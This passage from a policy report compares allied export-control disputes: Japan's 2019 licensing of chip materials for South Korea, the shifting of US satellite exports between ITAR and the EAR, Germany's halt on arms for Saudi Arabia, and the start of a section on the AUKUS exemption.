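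Chipmakers etch circuits and clean wafers with hydrogen fluoride, and print circuit patterns with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. Fluorinated polyimide protects flexible screens. The Heritage Foundation (2019), an American think tank, put Japan's share of world supply at 70% for hydrogen fluoride, 92% for photoresist and 94% for fluorinated polyimide.

### One licence per contract

Before the change, a Japanese company could ship these materials to South Korea repeatedly on one bulk licence, valid for up to three years, and did its own checks on buyers. From 4 July the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) checked every contract as well. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre that defends the change, lists the required paperwork in *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls* (2019), including the contract and a certificate that the goods would not be put to military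 use or passed on without consent. Exporters also had to apply to METI's head office in Tokyo instead of a local office. In *Japan to tighten export restrictions to Korea* (2019), the Tokyo lawyers Hashimoto and Morita expected each application to take about three months.

CISTEC's *On the Revision of Japan's Application of Export Controls* (2019) gives actual licence waits of 30 to 40 days for photoresist, about 15 days for fluorinated polyimide and 50 to 90 days for hydrogen fluoride gas. Liquid hydrogen fluoride took longest. Japan approved none until mid-November, more than four months after the change, according to Haggard and Kim in *Disrupting Supply Chains*. METI's standard limit is 90 days, counted from when the application is complete. Each licence lasted six months.

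The change covered only the grades that international agreements already controlled. The photoresist it covered was mainly the type used in extreme ultraviolet machines, and that type made up less than 1% of the quantity in its customs category. But most hydrogen fluoride pure enough for chipmaking needed a licence.

### Off the trusted list

Japan called its trusted destinations "white countries" until August 2019, when it renamed them Group A. AFP (2019) reported that South Korea was the only Asian country on the list and the first that Japan had ever removed.

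The removal took effect on 28 August. Exporters to South Korea lost the general bulk licence, which requires only simple internal checks. Companies with stricter checks could still use a "special general" bulk licence to export nearly the same goods without waiting for approval of each sale. South Korea also lost its exemption from "catch-all" controls, under which even an unlisted product needs a licence if the exporter knows it may go into weapons, or if METI tells the exporter to apply. BIS has a similar power, which it exercises through "is-informed" letters.

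CISTEC points out that METI moved no other product to individual licences. South Koreans had feared much wider restrictions. According to Haggard and Kim, about half of the country's imports from Japan could in principle have needed a licence, and South Korea bought 82 of the products under catch-all controls only from Japan. CISTEC attributes this fear to a misunderstanding, because removal from South Korea's own trusted list generally does mean individual licences. CISTEC was right about the Japanese rules, but Korean manufacturers could not know how often METI would use its new power.

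### Security or retaliation

METI said on 1 July that trust between the two countries had broken down and that "inappropriate cases" had occurred in exports to South Korea. It never described the cases, saying that they concerned individual companies' business. According to CISTEC, METI also complained that the two governments' export-control officials had stopped holding talks, although Japan had asked for them. The Phnom Penh Post reports that the officials had held regular talks until June 2016.

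CISTEC inferred from public reports which incidents might have led Japan to change its licensing. Japan shipped about 36,800 tons of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in 2018, and Korean chipmakers sent about 4,000 tons on to the Chinese provinces of Shaanxi, where Samsung has its Xi'an plant, and Jiangsu, where SK Hynix has its Wuxi plant. Seoul had licensed these re-exports, but Japan had licensed the chemical only for use in South Korea. If the reports are right, this broke the terms of the Japanese licences, though the chemical went to the chipmakers' own plants and not to a weapons programme. CISTEC also cites 156 illegal exports of sensitive goods by Korean companies, two of them involving hydrogen fluoride, which South Korean officials had caught and the government had reported to lawmakers.

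Seoul saw the change as retaliation for a 2018 ruling in which South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled the matter. Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, defended the new rules on national security grounds, but he also cited South Korea's failure to offer "satisfactory solutions" at the recent G20 summit, according to the Associated Press (2019). Given that remark, the labour dispute probably played some part, even if METI's worries about re-exports were real.

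### From chemicals to military intelligence

Seoul had warned that it would review security cooperation if Japan took South Korea off its trusted list. On 22 August it announced that it would end GSOMIA, a 2016 agreement under which the two countries share military intelligence, mainly about North Korea. In September it complained to the WTO about the rules on the three materials and dropped Japan from its own trusted list.

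The United States pressed both allies to settle. On 22 November, hours before GSOMIA was due to lapse, Seoul suspended its notice to end the agreement and paused its WTO case, and Japan agreed to resume the export-control talks. Officials met in Tokyo on 16 December, and four days later METI allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales. South Korea seems to have brought Japan back to the talks by threatening to end the intelligence agreement, at some risk to its own defence.

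The truce lasted about six months. South Korea revived the WTO complaint in June 2020, arguing that it had already met Japan's concerns. Japan's trade minister, Hiroshi Kajiyama, called this "deeply regrettable" in METI's *Press Conference by Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry Kajiyama* (2020). The WTO set up a panel, but the two countries' export-control officials did not hold formal talks again for three years.

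The settlement came under a new South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who wanted better relations with Japan. On 6 March 2023 his government announced that a Korean foundation would pay the wartime workers and that it would open talks on the trade dispute. Ten days later METI concluded that South Korea had improved its export controls. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) cites both this improvement and South Korea's promise to withdraw its WTO complaint as grounds for easing the rules. The complaint had no bearing on whether South Korea would keep hydrogen fluoride secure, so the decision looks at least partly like a bargain.

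Japan restored bulk licences for the three materials on 23 March and returned South Korea to the trusted list on 21 July. The two ministries also signed a memorandum promising to hold regular talks, and to talk promptly if either side finds a problem. If such an arrangement had been working in 2019, METI could have discussed the re-exports to China with South Korea before it changed the rules.

Drezner's theory that allies usually yield to pressure fits this case poorly. South Korea retaliated and held out for more than three years, and a change of government in Seoul explains the payment plan better than Japan's licence change does. The dispute may have led South Korea to tighten its export controls, but METI never published what had been wrong with the old ones.

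### The six questions

Japan gave exporters of the three materials three days' notice, as little as Singapore got in 2026. It took longer to remove South Korea from its trusted list, with a public comment period and eight weeks between the first announcement and the effective date.

METI published which documents it required and which grades it controlled. It did not publish criteria for staying on the trusted list, so South Korea could not tell what would get it reinstated.

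Decisions took from about two weeks to more than four months, and were slowest for the material that Japan was most worried about.

METI gave general reasons but withheld the cases behind them. Withholding the cases may have protected companies' secrets, but it left Seoul unable to fix or rebut anything specific.

The July announcement made no exception for existing orders, so a supplier halfway through a contract needed a new licence for anything it shipped from 4 July.

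Japan took nearly 45 months to restore bulk licences for all three materials and almost 47 to restore trusted status. The delay hardly mattered to most photoresist customers, because their grades had never needed a licence. Hydrogen fluoride buyers had found other suppliers by then.

### Imports of the three materials

The most careful measurement is in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024). It uses monthly data up to May 2021 to compare Japan's exports of the three materials to South Korea with its exports of similar chemicals and its sales to other countries. To test whether a change could be due to chance, Makioka and Zhang ran the same calculation 1,000 times on products and countries that the new rules did not cover.

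| Material | Main sources of South Korea's imports, 2018 | After July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | China 63%, Japan 32%, Taiwan 4% | Imports from Japan collapsed and stayed low. Imports from the United States and Taiwan rose. |
| Photoresist | Japan 88%, United States 7%, China 3% | Imports from Japan rose sharply in July, dipped for a few months and recovered. Imports from Belgium rose. |
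| Fluorinated polyimide | United States 26%, China 25%, Japan 21% | No clear change |

The July jump in photoresist was probably stockpiling. The rise in imports from Belgium lasted into 2021 and came more from higher prices than from larger quantities. Belgian photoresist had cost South Korea under $6 a kilogram in 2018, while the extreme ultraviolet type costs $3,500 to $4,400. Press reports say Samsung bought the extreme ultraviolet type from a joint venture in Belgium between the Japanese company JSR and the research centre IMEC. A Japanese supplier thus kept its customer by shipping from a plant outside METI's jurisdiction.

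Makioka and Zhang estimate that the change cut Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea by 96.8% in the third quarter of 2019. The Korean customs data that Jeong reports in *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again* cover only the chipmaking grade, of which Japan had a larger share.

| Period | Imports from Japan | Imports from elsewhere | Japan's share |
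|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $66.9 million | $92.7 million | 41.9% |
| 2020 | $9.4 million | $63.5 million | 12.9% |
| January to November 2021 | $11.1 million | $70.9 million | 13.6% |

Imports from other countries fell too, so foreign suppliers as a group did not make up for Japan's lost sales. Korean companies made more of the product themselves. A researcher at the Korea International Trade Association told Jeong that the companies were importing less-refined hydrogen fluoride, from China among other places, and processing it at home. China's share of the imports rose by 17.7 percentage points, so South Korea replaced some of its dependence on Japan with dependence on China.

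Kwon reported in *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times* that Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea reached 794 tons in December 2019, 838 times the November figure. That was still only about a quarter of the monthly average in 2018.

### Why buyers did not switch back

Mizuho Bank (2023), in a study published the week Japan restored bulk licences, predicted that hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea would not recover. Korean chipmakers had known since Japan's 2011 earthquake that relying on Japanese materials was risky. But testing a substitute meant stopping a production line, and Japanese imports were cheap and reliable enough that chipmakers did not run the tests. Japan's rule change gave them a reason to run them. By January 2020, the Korean company Soulbrain was making hydrogen fluoride of 99.9999999999% purity. Once a chipmaker has adopted a substitute,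 switching back would mean changing the production recipe again, which chipmakers dislike.

Sunk costs therefore kept buyers from returning, just as they make a company wait for a licence. Japan could restore the old terms in a day, but its customers could not recover the money they had spent on alternatives.

The South Korean government helped by raising its budget for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won in 2020, and by offering 2.5 trillion won in loans for investing in foreign companies with the necessary technology. The American company DuPont announced a $28 million photoresist plant in South Korea. The subsidies may have mattered less than their size suggests. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) found that listed Korean companies able to make the restricted materials expanded their plants and sales after 2019 but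 did not spend more on research. It also found no evidence that the subsidies increased research spending, though subsidised companies became more profitable. This suggests that much of the know-how already existed and that the companies had lacked a customer willing to try it.

Shares in Stella Chemifa, a Japanese company and leading maker of hydrogen fluoride, fell 16% in the five weeks after the announcement. Japanese suppliers as a whole suffered less because they found other buyers, especially in the United States. Makioka and Zhang found no fall in Japanese production of semiconductor-related products. They also found that Japanese companies' subsidiaries in South Korea increased their output, so some of the work moved abroad but stayed within Japanese companies.

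### Chip output

South Korean chip factories kept running after the licence change. In October 2019 South Korea's trade ministry acknowledged that it had no reports of damage to production, though Seoul had warned the WTO in July of worldwide harm. Haggard and Kim found no significant change in the Korean chip industry's profitability between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. Chip exports dipped late in 2019, but demand for memory chips was weak everywhere, so Makioka and Zhang call the evidence inconclusive.

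The threat of refusals may have done more harm than the refusals themselves. In a September 2019 survey of 1,051 Korean manufacturers, nearly 80% expected no harm, but 60% of the chipmakers expected their subcontractors' production to suffer. South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands fell by an estimated 98.6% in the third quarter and recovered soon afterwards. Makioka and Zhang suggest that chipmakers put off buying machines while they were unsure whether they could get the chemicals to run them. The weak memory chip market could also explain part of the fall.

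### Trade since 2023

Asia Economy reported in April 2023 that Korean chip companies expected little immediate change when Japan eased the rules, because they had spent four years diversifying. The later figures are limited but support that expectation. SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) puts South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports at $60 million in 2024, down from $160 million in 2018. The 2018 figure matches imports from all countries, so the 2024 figure is also a total, and Japan must have sold less that year than the $66.9 million it sold before the dispute.

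Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell from 93.2% in 2018 to 65.4% in 2024, even though the rules had barely affected this trade at first. The fall overstates the loss to Japanese companies, because customs data record where a product was made, not who owns the factory. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, for instance, began making extreme ultraviolet photoresist in South Korea in 2021.

Japanese companies still hold 97% of the market for that type, and they dominate the dry form of hydrogen fluoride needed to make the most advanced chips. TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025) reports that SK Hynix also relies on Japanese materials and equipment to stack the high-bandwidth memory used in AI servers. Six years after the dispute began, South Korea had replaced the Japanese imports that its own companies could learn to make, but it still bought the rest from Japan.

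## Satellites under arms rules and under commercial rules

Since 1976 the United States has mostly licensed exports of commercial communications satellites as if they were weapons, under the State Department's ITAR. From 1996 to 1999 and again since November 2014, BIS has instead licensed them as ordinary dual-use items under the EAR, so the two systems can be compared on one product. Most of the affected buyers were friendly, with allies buying 73% of American space exports in the years after 2003.

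### Why Congress moved satellites to the State Department

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, failed catastrophically. The insurance broker wanted an explanation before arranging cover for more Chinese launches. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, joined a committee that reviewed the Chinese findings, disagreed with them and suggested two other possible causes. According to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), no American official took part. The Defense Department concluded that the committee had very likely led China to the real fault. Satellite launchers and ballistic missiles share much of their technology, so Congress feared that the advice had improved Chinese missiles.

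Congress responded with *Public Law 105-261*, the defence act for 1999, which moved all satellites to the State Department's arms list from 15 March 1999. In the act, Congress declared that business interests must not come before national security.

Moving satellite licensing from Commerce to the State Department only partly addressed the offence. The engineers had broken the law by advising on a rocket without a State Department licence, which they had needed even while Commerce was licensing the satellites. The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) noted that this requirement had "long existed". GAO, Congress's auditor, had offered a better argument for the move in 1998, warning that Commerce might control technical information less clearly and that the Defense Department had lost influence over decisions.

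The two departments also worked at different speeds. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* contrasted Commerce's published rules and 90-day timetable with State's open-ended reviews and smaller staff.

### What an allied customer had to wait for

Congress exempted launches in NATO countries and other major allies from its strictest new measures, such as Pentagon monitors paid for by the exporter. The State Department reserved the right to apply those measures to allies anyway, and some of its other requirements had no exemption for them. A European operator buying an American satellite could meet controls at every stage:

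- Before the sale, the American maker needed a technical assistance agreement, a State Department approval for sharing know-how, to discuss the design or bid for the work. The average wait rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.
- For large contracts, the department also had to notify Congress, but only after the customer had signed. Some customers refused to sign until Congress had been through its review. One supplier said the step added six to nine months.
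- To insure the launch, the maker needed a licence to send technical data to the underwriters, even in London.
- Where the Pentagon did send monitors, it wanted 45 days' notice of meetings overseas. One company put the cost at more than $300,000 for an international programme.
- If the launch failed, American engineers needed separate approval to help find out why.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) drew on a compulsory BIS survey that 202 space businesses answered. It found that the State Department denied only about 1% of their applications, and about a quarter of those denials concerned allies. Allied buyers could therefore be almost sure of approval, but they had little idea when it would come. The companies estimated that the arms rules had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, mainly because approvals took so long.

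Compliance cost the industry $49 million a year. The largest companies spent about 1% of their foreign sales on it, while the smallest suppliers spent 6% to 8%. Sixteen percent of companies said they had decided not to apply for licences in future.

### American parts in European satellites

Under the "see-through" rule, American arms controls still applied to a part after it was built into a finished product. A French satellite containing one controlled American part needed State Department permission to go to another country, however little the part was worth. It could not go to China for launch without a presidential waiver.

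The French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites without such parts as "ITAR-free" in 2002, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, took over the line. The first of these satellites flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. European governments helped with individual parts. After the European Space Agency studied the effect of the American rules for a year, a European star tracker, a device that steers a satellite by the stars, was redesigned with French components in place of American ones.

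Hoffner reports that the State Department found American parts in the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable of the satellites sold as ITAR-free. Suppliers such as Aeroflex, a New York company, had shipped the parts without the necessary licences and later paid fines. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space had dropped the whole ITAR-free range.

Most customers for these satellites wanted access to Chinese rockets. They objected to a ban whose terms were clear, so faster or more predictable licensing would not have satisfied them.

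Parts suppliers give better evidence about uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 3,780 organisations for its *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). By Hoffner's count, 257 said that the controls had led foreign buyers to avoid American products or design them out. One very large company blamed "the restrictions and uncertainty that our export controls cause". Another supplier said customers in allied countries treated it as the "supplier of last choice". These firms wanted looser rules, but they describe buyers who had no interest in launching from China responding as advocates of predictability would expect.

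### What happened to America's market share

The Air Force study compared American market share before and after the 1999 change in three ways. The last row covers only satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation.

| American share of | Before | 1999 to 2001 | 2002 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996 to 1998) | 52% | 42% |
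| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994 to 1998) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994 to 1998) | 66% | 62% |

Europe's share of all commercial communications satellites launched rose from 9% to 23% over the same years. For a decade, industry groups and officials cited such figures as proof that the arms rules had driven customers to Europe. The U.S. share did fall, but other things changed at the same time, so the figures alone don't prove that the rules caused it.

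The telecoms bust explains part of the fall in America's share of launches. American companies had built most of the large low-orbit fleets of the late 1990s, and two of the operators, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt soon afterwards. Without low-orbit satellites, America's share fell by 10 percentage points instead of 19. The bust does not explain the whole decline, because world revenue from making satellites averaged about $10 billion a year in both 1996 to 1998 and 2002 to 2006, while American revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion.

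European governments were also investing directly in their satellite makers, which introduced three new basic models in five years, while American makers had introduced none since 1999. Lewis, in *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology*, expected such governments to keep paying for satellite industries out of national pride and to avoid an American monopoly. They would probably have done much of this regardless of the American rules.

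The euro was worth about 90 US cents in 2001 and about $1.47 in 2008, so European satellites were cheap for dollar buyers early in the decade and expensive later. Because operators usually order a satellite at least three years before launch, these exchange rate changes fit both the fall in the American share and its later recovery.

American rockets offer a crude comparison, because they were under arms rules both before and after 1999. Their share of the international commercial launch market still halved, from 40% in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–2006, mainly because foreign rockets were cheaper.

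The delay between order and launch also weakens the "before" figures. Statisticians record a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, so many of the satellites counted from 1996 to 1998 had been ordered while the State Department was still in charge. Hoffner adds that most studies' figures end before 2009, when the American share was already back near its old level. In 2013, with satellites still under arms rules, it reached 69%, higher than before the change.

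The companies' estimates suggest a smaller effect than the market shares do. Lost sales of $2.35 billion over four years come to $588 million a year, about a quarter of the $2.4 billion fall in annual satellite revenue. The lost-sales figure includes other space products, and companies had reason to exaggerate it, but it leaves out customers who never asked for a quote. In the 2014 survey, a much larger group of organisations put their losses at between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012, or $250 million to $500 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group quoted in Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*, claimed losses of $21 billion for 1999 to 2009. At about $2 billion a year, the rules would account for nearly the whole decline.

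The arms rules probably cost American makers sales, especially suppliers of parts, but they were not the main reason the American share fell, since it recovered while the rules were still in force.

### Whether the controls held China back

The controls were meant to deny China help with its rockets, but they did not stop its progress. Pollpeter (2023) told a US congressional commission that China had become a world leader in space and missile technology despite far-reaching American restrictions. He also said that foreign help had been instrumental in China's progress, which supports the original worry about the launch-failure committee. China might have reached this position sooner without the controls.

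*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, similarly found that satellite controls delayed rivals but could not stop them permanently, and that the controls became less effective as the technology spread. They worked best while a few countries controlled the supply chain. CSET wrote the study to inform controls on AI, where the supply of advanced chips is also concentrated in a few countries.

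The clearest effect of the arms rules was on China's commercial launch business. De Selding argues in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant* that the rules stunted China's business launching satellites for foreigners but failed to slow its rockets, because Chinese demand for launches was strong. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* counted only 15 Chinese commercial launches from 2002 to late 2008. The benefit of the restrictions has been shrinking. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) describes China offering other countries launches and satellite services to make them dependent on its technology.

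Nearly all of this benefit came from keeping American satellites and parts away from Chinese rockets. Making an American company wait 106 days to discuss a design with a Canadian customer added little to it. The see-through rule is easier to defend because, without some control on re-exports, a European builder could have sent American parts to China inside its own satellite.

### Back to Commerce in 2014

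In 2000, 2001 and 2004, reformers introduced bills to undo the 1999 change or soften it for allies, but all of them failed. Congress then ordered a study of the risks. In April 2012 the State and Defense departments reported that ordinary communications satellites, less powerful imaging satellites and most of their parts were not critical to national security and contained no technology unique to the United States. In the defence act for 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to reclassify them, which SpaceNews called a major victory for the industry. Hoffner thinks falling defence budgets also helped, because the government wanted commercial sales to support companies it could no longer fund as generously.

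Officials divided satellites by what they could do, not by who would use them. Commercial communications satellites moved to BIS. Sixteen sensitive technologies stayed on the arms list, as did satellites with certain military capabilities and many imaging satellites with a telescope aperture above 0.35 metres. Commenters called that limit out of date, and the State Department kept it but promised to review it within six months, according to the Federal Register (2014). Advice on fitting a satellite to a foreign rocket, or on why a launch failed, had started the dispute, and it stayed under the State Department's arms rules whoever owned the satellite.

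Allied customers benefited considerably from the move to commercial rules. Licence applications are now free and no longer require a purchase order, and licences last four years. Customers in A:5, the BIS group of close partners, can often buy without a licence under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. BIS counted 13 of the industry's 20 largest export destinations as eligible for the exception.

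The rule on parts changed most. *Export Control Reform* (Wolf, 2014), by the BIS official in charge of the change, sets out the new limits. A foreign satellite is free of American re-export control if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the allowance is zero. Suppose a French company builds a $100 million satellite with $10 million of such parts. It can sell the satellite to an operator in Brazil without US approval, but it could not send it to China for launch even if the satellite contained only one such part, worth $1,000.

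The reform removed most of the paperwork between allies but kept the ban that had a security purpose. A satellite that will fly on a Chinese rocket still cannot contain American parts, so one reason for avoiding them remains. Hoffner, writing six years later, thought the reform had made little difference to the market for this reason. Few complete ITAR-free satellites were on sale by 2013 anyway. It is harder to know how many European builders have gone back to American parts. An operator can choose differently each time it orders a satellite, but a builder that has tested a European component in orbit has much the same reason to keep it as a Korean chipmaker has to keep a new chemical. According to de Selding, makers of small satellites can now buy what they need around the world, so American rules matter less to them.

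### The six questions

| Question | Move to arms rules, 1999 | Return to commercial rules, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Five months from the act's signing, but State published its detailed rule a week after it took effect. | The government proposed the rule a year ahead, and gave six months between the final version and the main changes. |
| Criteria | All satellites counted as arms, however simple. | Published technical limits decide which system applies. |
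| Time | State had no deadline. Approval for technical talks averaged 106 days by 2006. | BIS has 90 days, and many sales to close allies need no licence. |
| Reasons | Congress explained its fears about China, but not why allies needed the same licences. | State answered public comments and explained why it rejected some. |
| Existing contracts | Commerce kept control of licences already issued and applications already filed. | The change mostly loosened controls, so contracts had less need of protection. |
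| Reversal | More than 15 years | The government has not reversed it. |

Congress gave months of notice before the 1999 change and protected pending applications, two things often missing in the AI cases. The change's main weakness was that it was hard to reverse. A statute binds a government more firmly than a press release does, and the president could not correct this one without an act of Congress, even after the government's own departments judged the rule too broad.

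## Arms licences between allies: Germany's refusals and the AUKUS exemption

Arms export rules suit weapons better than commercial satellites, most of which are ordinary goods that companies sell to each other, but allies still quarrel over them. In 2018 Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which held up British sales of jets with German parts. In 2024, by contrast, the United States, Britain and Australia dropped many licence requirements for arms trade among approved users in the three countries.

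### How arms sales differ from commercial trade

Most buyers of major weapons are states, so governments that license these sales are usually deciding which other states to arm. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) reports that the United States sells or provides arms to more than 100 governments and international organisations, and that the Defense Department and other agencies have separate procedures for deciding which technology to release. Allies can judge the same customer differently. Germany halted arms for Saudi Arabia in 2018, while the United States added the kingdom to the "major non-NATO allies" in its arms rules in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026).

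Governments can also refuse arms licences on wider grounds than chip licences. An arms licensing office considers the risk of diversion, as BIS does for chips, and how the buyer itself might use the weapon, for example to bomb a neighbouring country or shoot protesters.

A weapon needs spare parts, ammunition and repairs for decades, and many of these also need export approval. Saudi Arabia has flown Tornado jets since the 1980s and was still seeking European equipment for them in 2022. A country that buys a jet therefore depends on the supplier's government for as long as the jet flies, even if elections change that government.

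ITAR also covers knobs, hoses, gauges, hinges and passenger seats that are specially designed for military equipment. In October 2026 the State Department proposed freeing these parts, along with some equipment that has lost its military features, according to Legal 500's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Omnibus Amendments Proposed Rule* (2026). The proposal would still control a former attack helicopter that now only fights wildfires, because its airframe was built to carry munitions. For sensitive equipment, the exporter, the foreign recipient and the final user generally also have to sign a certificate promising not to pass it on (Legal 500, *ITAR Reform In 2026*, 2026).

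### Buying from the US government or from a company

An ally can buy American weapons in two ways, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) sets out.

| | Government sale | Company sale |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The US government | An American company registered with the State Department |
| Main document | A letter of offer, which the buyer accepts | A contract, plus a State Department export licence |
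| Do ITAR rules apply? | No | Yes |
| Role of Congress | The president must notify Congress of large sales, and Congress can block them with a joint resolution. | The same |
| Does the AUKUS exemption apply? | No | Yes |

A government sale probably gives the buyer more certainty once both sides have signed, because the government that could refuse a licence is the seller. A company sale gives the buyer more freedom to negotiate, but the company can sign a contract and then fail to get the licence. Jessica Lewis, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2023 that the "vast majority" of arms trade between the United States and Australia went through government sales.

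### Germany's halt on arms for Saudi Arabia

Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul in October 2018, and within weeks Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said in February 2019 that future decisions would depend on the war in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition was fighting Houthi rebels (ANSA, 2019). Norway and Denmark also halted future arms deals, but Britain and France did not.

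Saudi Arabia could easily do without German weapons, since Germany supplied just under 2% of its arms imports, according to Middle East Eye's *UK urges Germany to reconsider ban on arms sales to Saudi Arabia*. Britain depended more on German parts because it builds the Eurofighter Typhoon with Germany, Italy and Spain, and it was negotiating a £10 billion sale of 48 Typhoons to Riyadh. Germany's halt on arms sales to Riyadh covered even tiny German parts in weapons made elsewhere, and it affected more than 500 suppliers of the British arms maker BAE Systems, according to The New Arab's *In angry letter, UK 'pressures' Germany to resume Saudi arms sales*. It also held up licences for parts of the Meteor, an air-to-air missile that the European company MBDA makes for the Typhoon.

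Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, protested to Maas in a letter of 7 February 2019. He asked Germany to exempt the Eurofighter and the older Tornado at once and warned of "a loss of confidence in the credibility of Germany as a partner", DW reported. British companies could not fulfil several Saudi contracts, and customers were threatening BAE with compensation claims. Hunt also estimated that German arms makers could lose €2.3 billion in revenue by 2026, according to DW's *Germany rebuffs UK over Saudi arms exports*.

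Hunt visited Berlin two weeks later and argued that cutting commercial ties would weaken Britain's influence over Riyadh and British efforts to end the war, but Maas kept the ban. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, had asked the previous autumn what arms sales had to do with Khashoggi and called demands for a halt "pure demagoguery", according to Shephard Media's *Germany under fire for Saudi arms export ban*.

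Germany had a reasonable case for including parts in its ban. If it had banned only complete weapons, German components would still have reached the war in Yemen inside British jets. The United States controls re-exports of American parts for the same reason. A House of Lords committee had also just called on Britain to suspend some of its own exports to Saudi Arabia.

Most of the cost fell on Britain. Riyadh could still buy from the United States and France, while British companies faced penalties for breaking contracts because of a decision in Berlin. Drezner's theory explains why allies give in to pressure, but Germany wanted nothing that Britain could concede. Hans Christoph Atzpodien, the head of Germany's defence industry association, said the country was losing the ability to work with its closest European allies because of its export practices.

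### The Franco-German agreement

France had the same problem as Britain. It continued to sell weapons to Saudi Arabia, but Germany could in effect veto exports of anything the two countries made together. The disagreement held back plans for joint tanks, combat jets and drones, because both governments thought those projects would be profitable only with exports. In October 2019 Macron and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, reached a legally binding deal in Toulouse, according to DW's *Germany, France reach arms export deal*.

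In the Debré-Schmidt agreement of 1971, France and Germany had already promised not to veto each other's exports. Hogan Lovells' *UK's accession to the Agreement on Defence Export Controls* says the agreement did not provide a strong enough framework, and both countries still vetoed exports that contained their components.

France, Germany and Spain signed a revised version on 17 September 2021, and it took effect on 9 June 2022. Britain joined on 5 December 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*. Army Technology's *UK signs up to European defence export treaty* attributes the delay in Britain's joining to friction after Brexit. Italy, the fourth Eurofighter partner, has not joined. The treaty text, which Britain has published as the UK Government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, covers three kinds of export:

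- **Joint government programmes.** A partner that wants to sell to another country must tell the others well before formal negotiations begin.
- **Industrial projects.** Companies from the member countries can ask their governments to recognise a joint project. Recognition protects the project's later exports.
- **Small shares.** If one member's parts make up no more than 20% of the value of a finished system, its government must license them "without delay".

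If a French company sells a €100 million radar system outside the four countries, with €15 million of German parts and €15 million of Spanish ones, Germany and Spain must both license their parts promptly, because each country's share is counted separately under the treaty. If the German parts were worth €25 million, Germany would have to do this only if the French and German governments had recognised the radar as a joint project. The system's value excludes spare parts, training and repairs, but these get the same prompt licensing.

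The 20% rule has a long list of exceptions, including machine guns, ammunition, bombs, missiles, tank turrets and the engines of military aircraft. A French military jet with a German engine does not qualify, even if the engine accounts for less than 20% of the jet's value.

Under the 20% rule, the country that exports the finished system is solely responsible for judging whether the sale meets the members' shared international commitments. These include the Arms Trade Treaty and, for EU members, common rules on arms exports. Germany therefore largely leaves it to France to judge human rights concerns when German parts make up only a small share of a French system.

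In all three categories a government may object only in "exceptional situations", when an export compromises its direct interests or national security. For joint programmes and recognised projects it has two months to object. High-level talks must immediately follow any objection. A member can leave with six months' notice, but it must still honour the agreement for any licence that a company applied for before the departure takes effect. None of the AI rules protects pending applications as clearly.

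If the treaty had covered the Typhoon sale in 2019, Germany would have had to argue that British jets for Riyadh threatened Germany itself, and the murder of a Saudi journalist is not obviously such a threat. But nobody has defined "direct interests", and no court can overrule a government that invokes them. Britain also says in a government policy paper that it will keep assessing every application against its own criteria.

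The treaty's record is hard to judge because governments don't have to publish their objections under it. In September 2022, three months after the treaty took effect, Germany approved €36 million of equipment and ammunition for Saudi Eurofighters and Tornados, DW reported. The approvals were part of a joint programme with Britain, Italy and Spain, and only Spain among those three was then in the treaty. In January 2024 Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said her government would no longer oppose the sale of more Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia. Britain was still outside the treaty, so the change owed more to German politics than to the treaty's rules.

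### The AUKUS exemption

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Its main project is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and a second strand, "Pillar Two", covers other advanced military technology. Companies in the three countries complained that American arms licensing slowed joint work.

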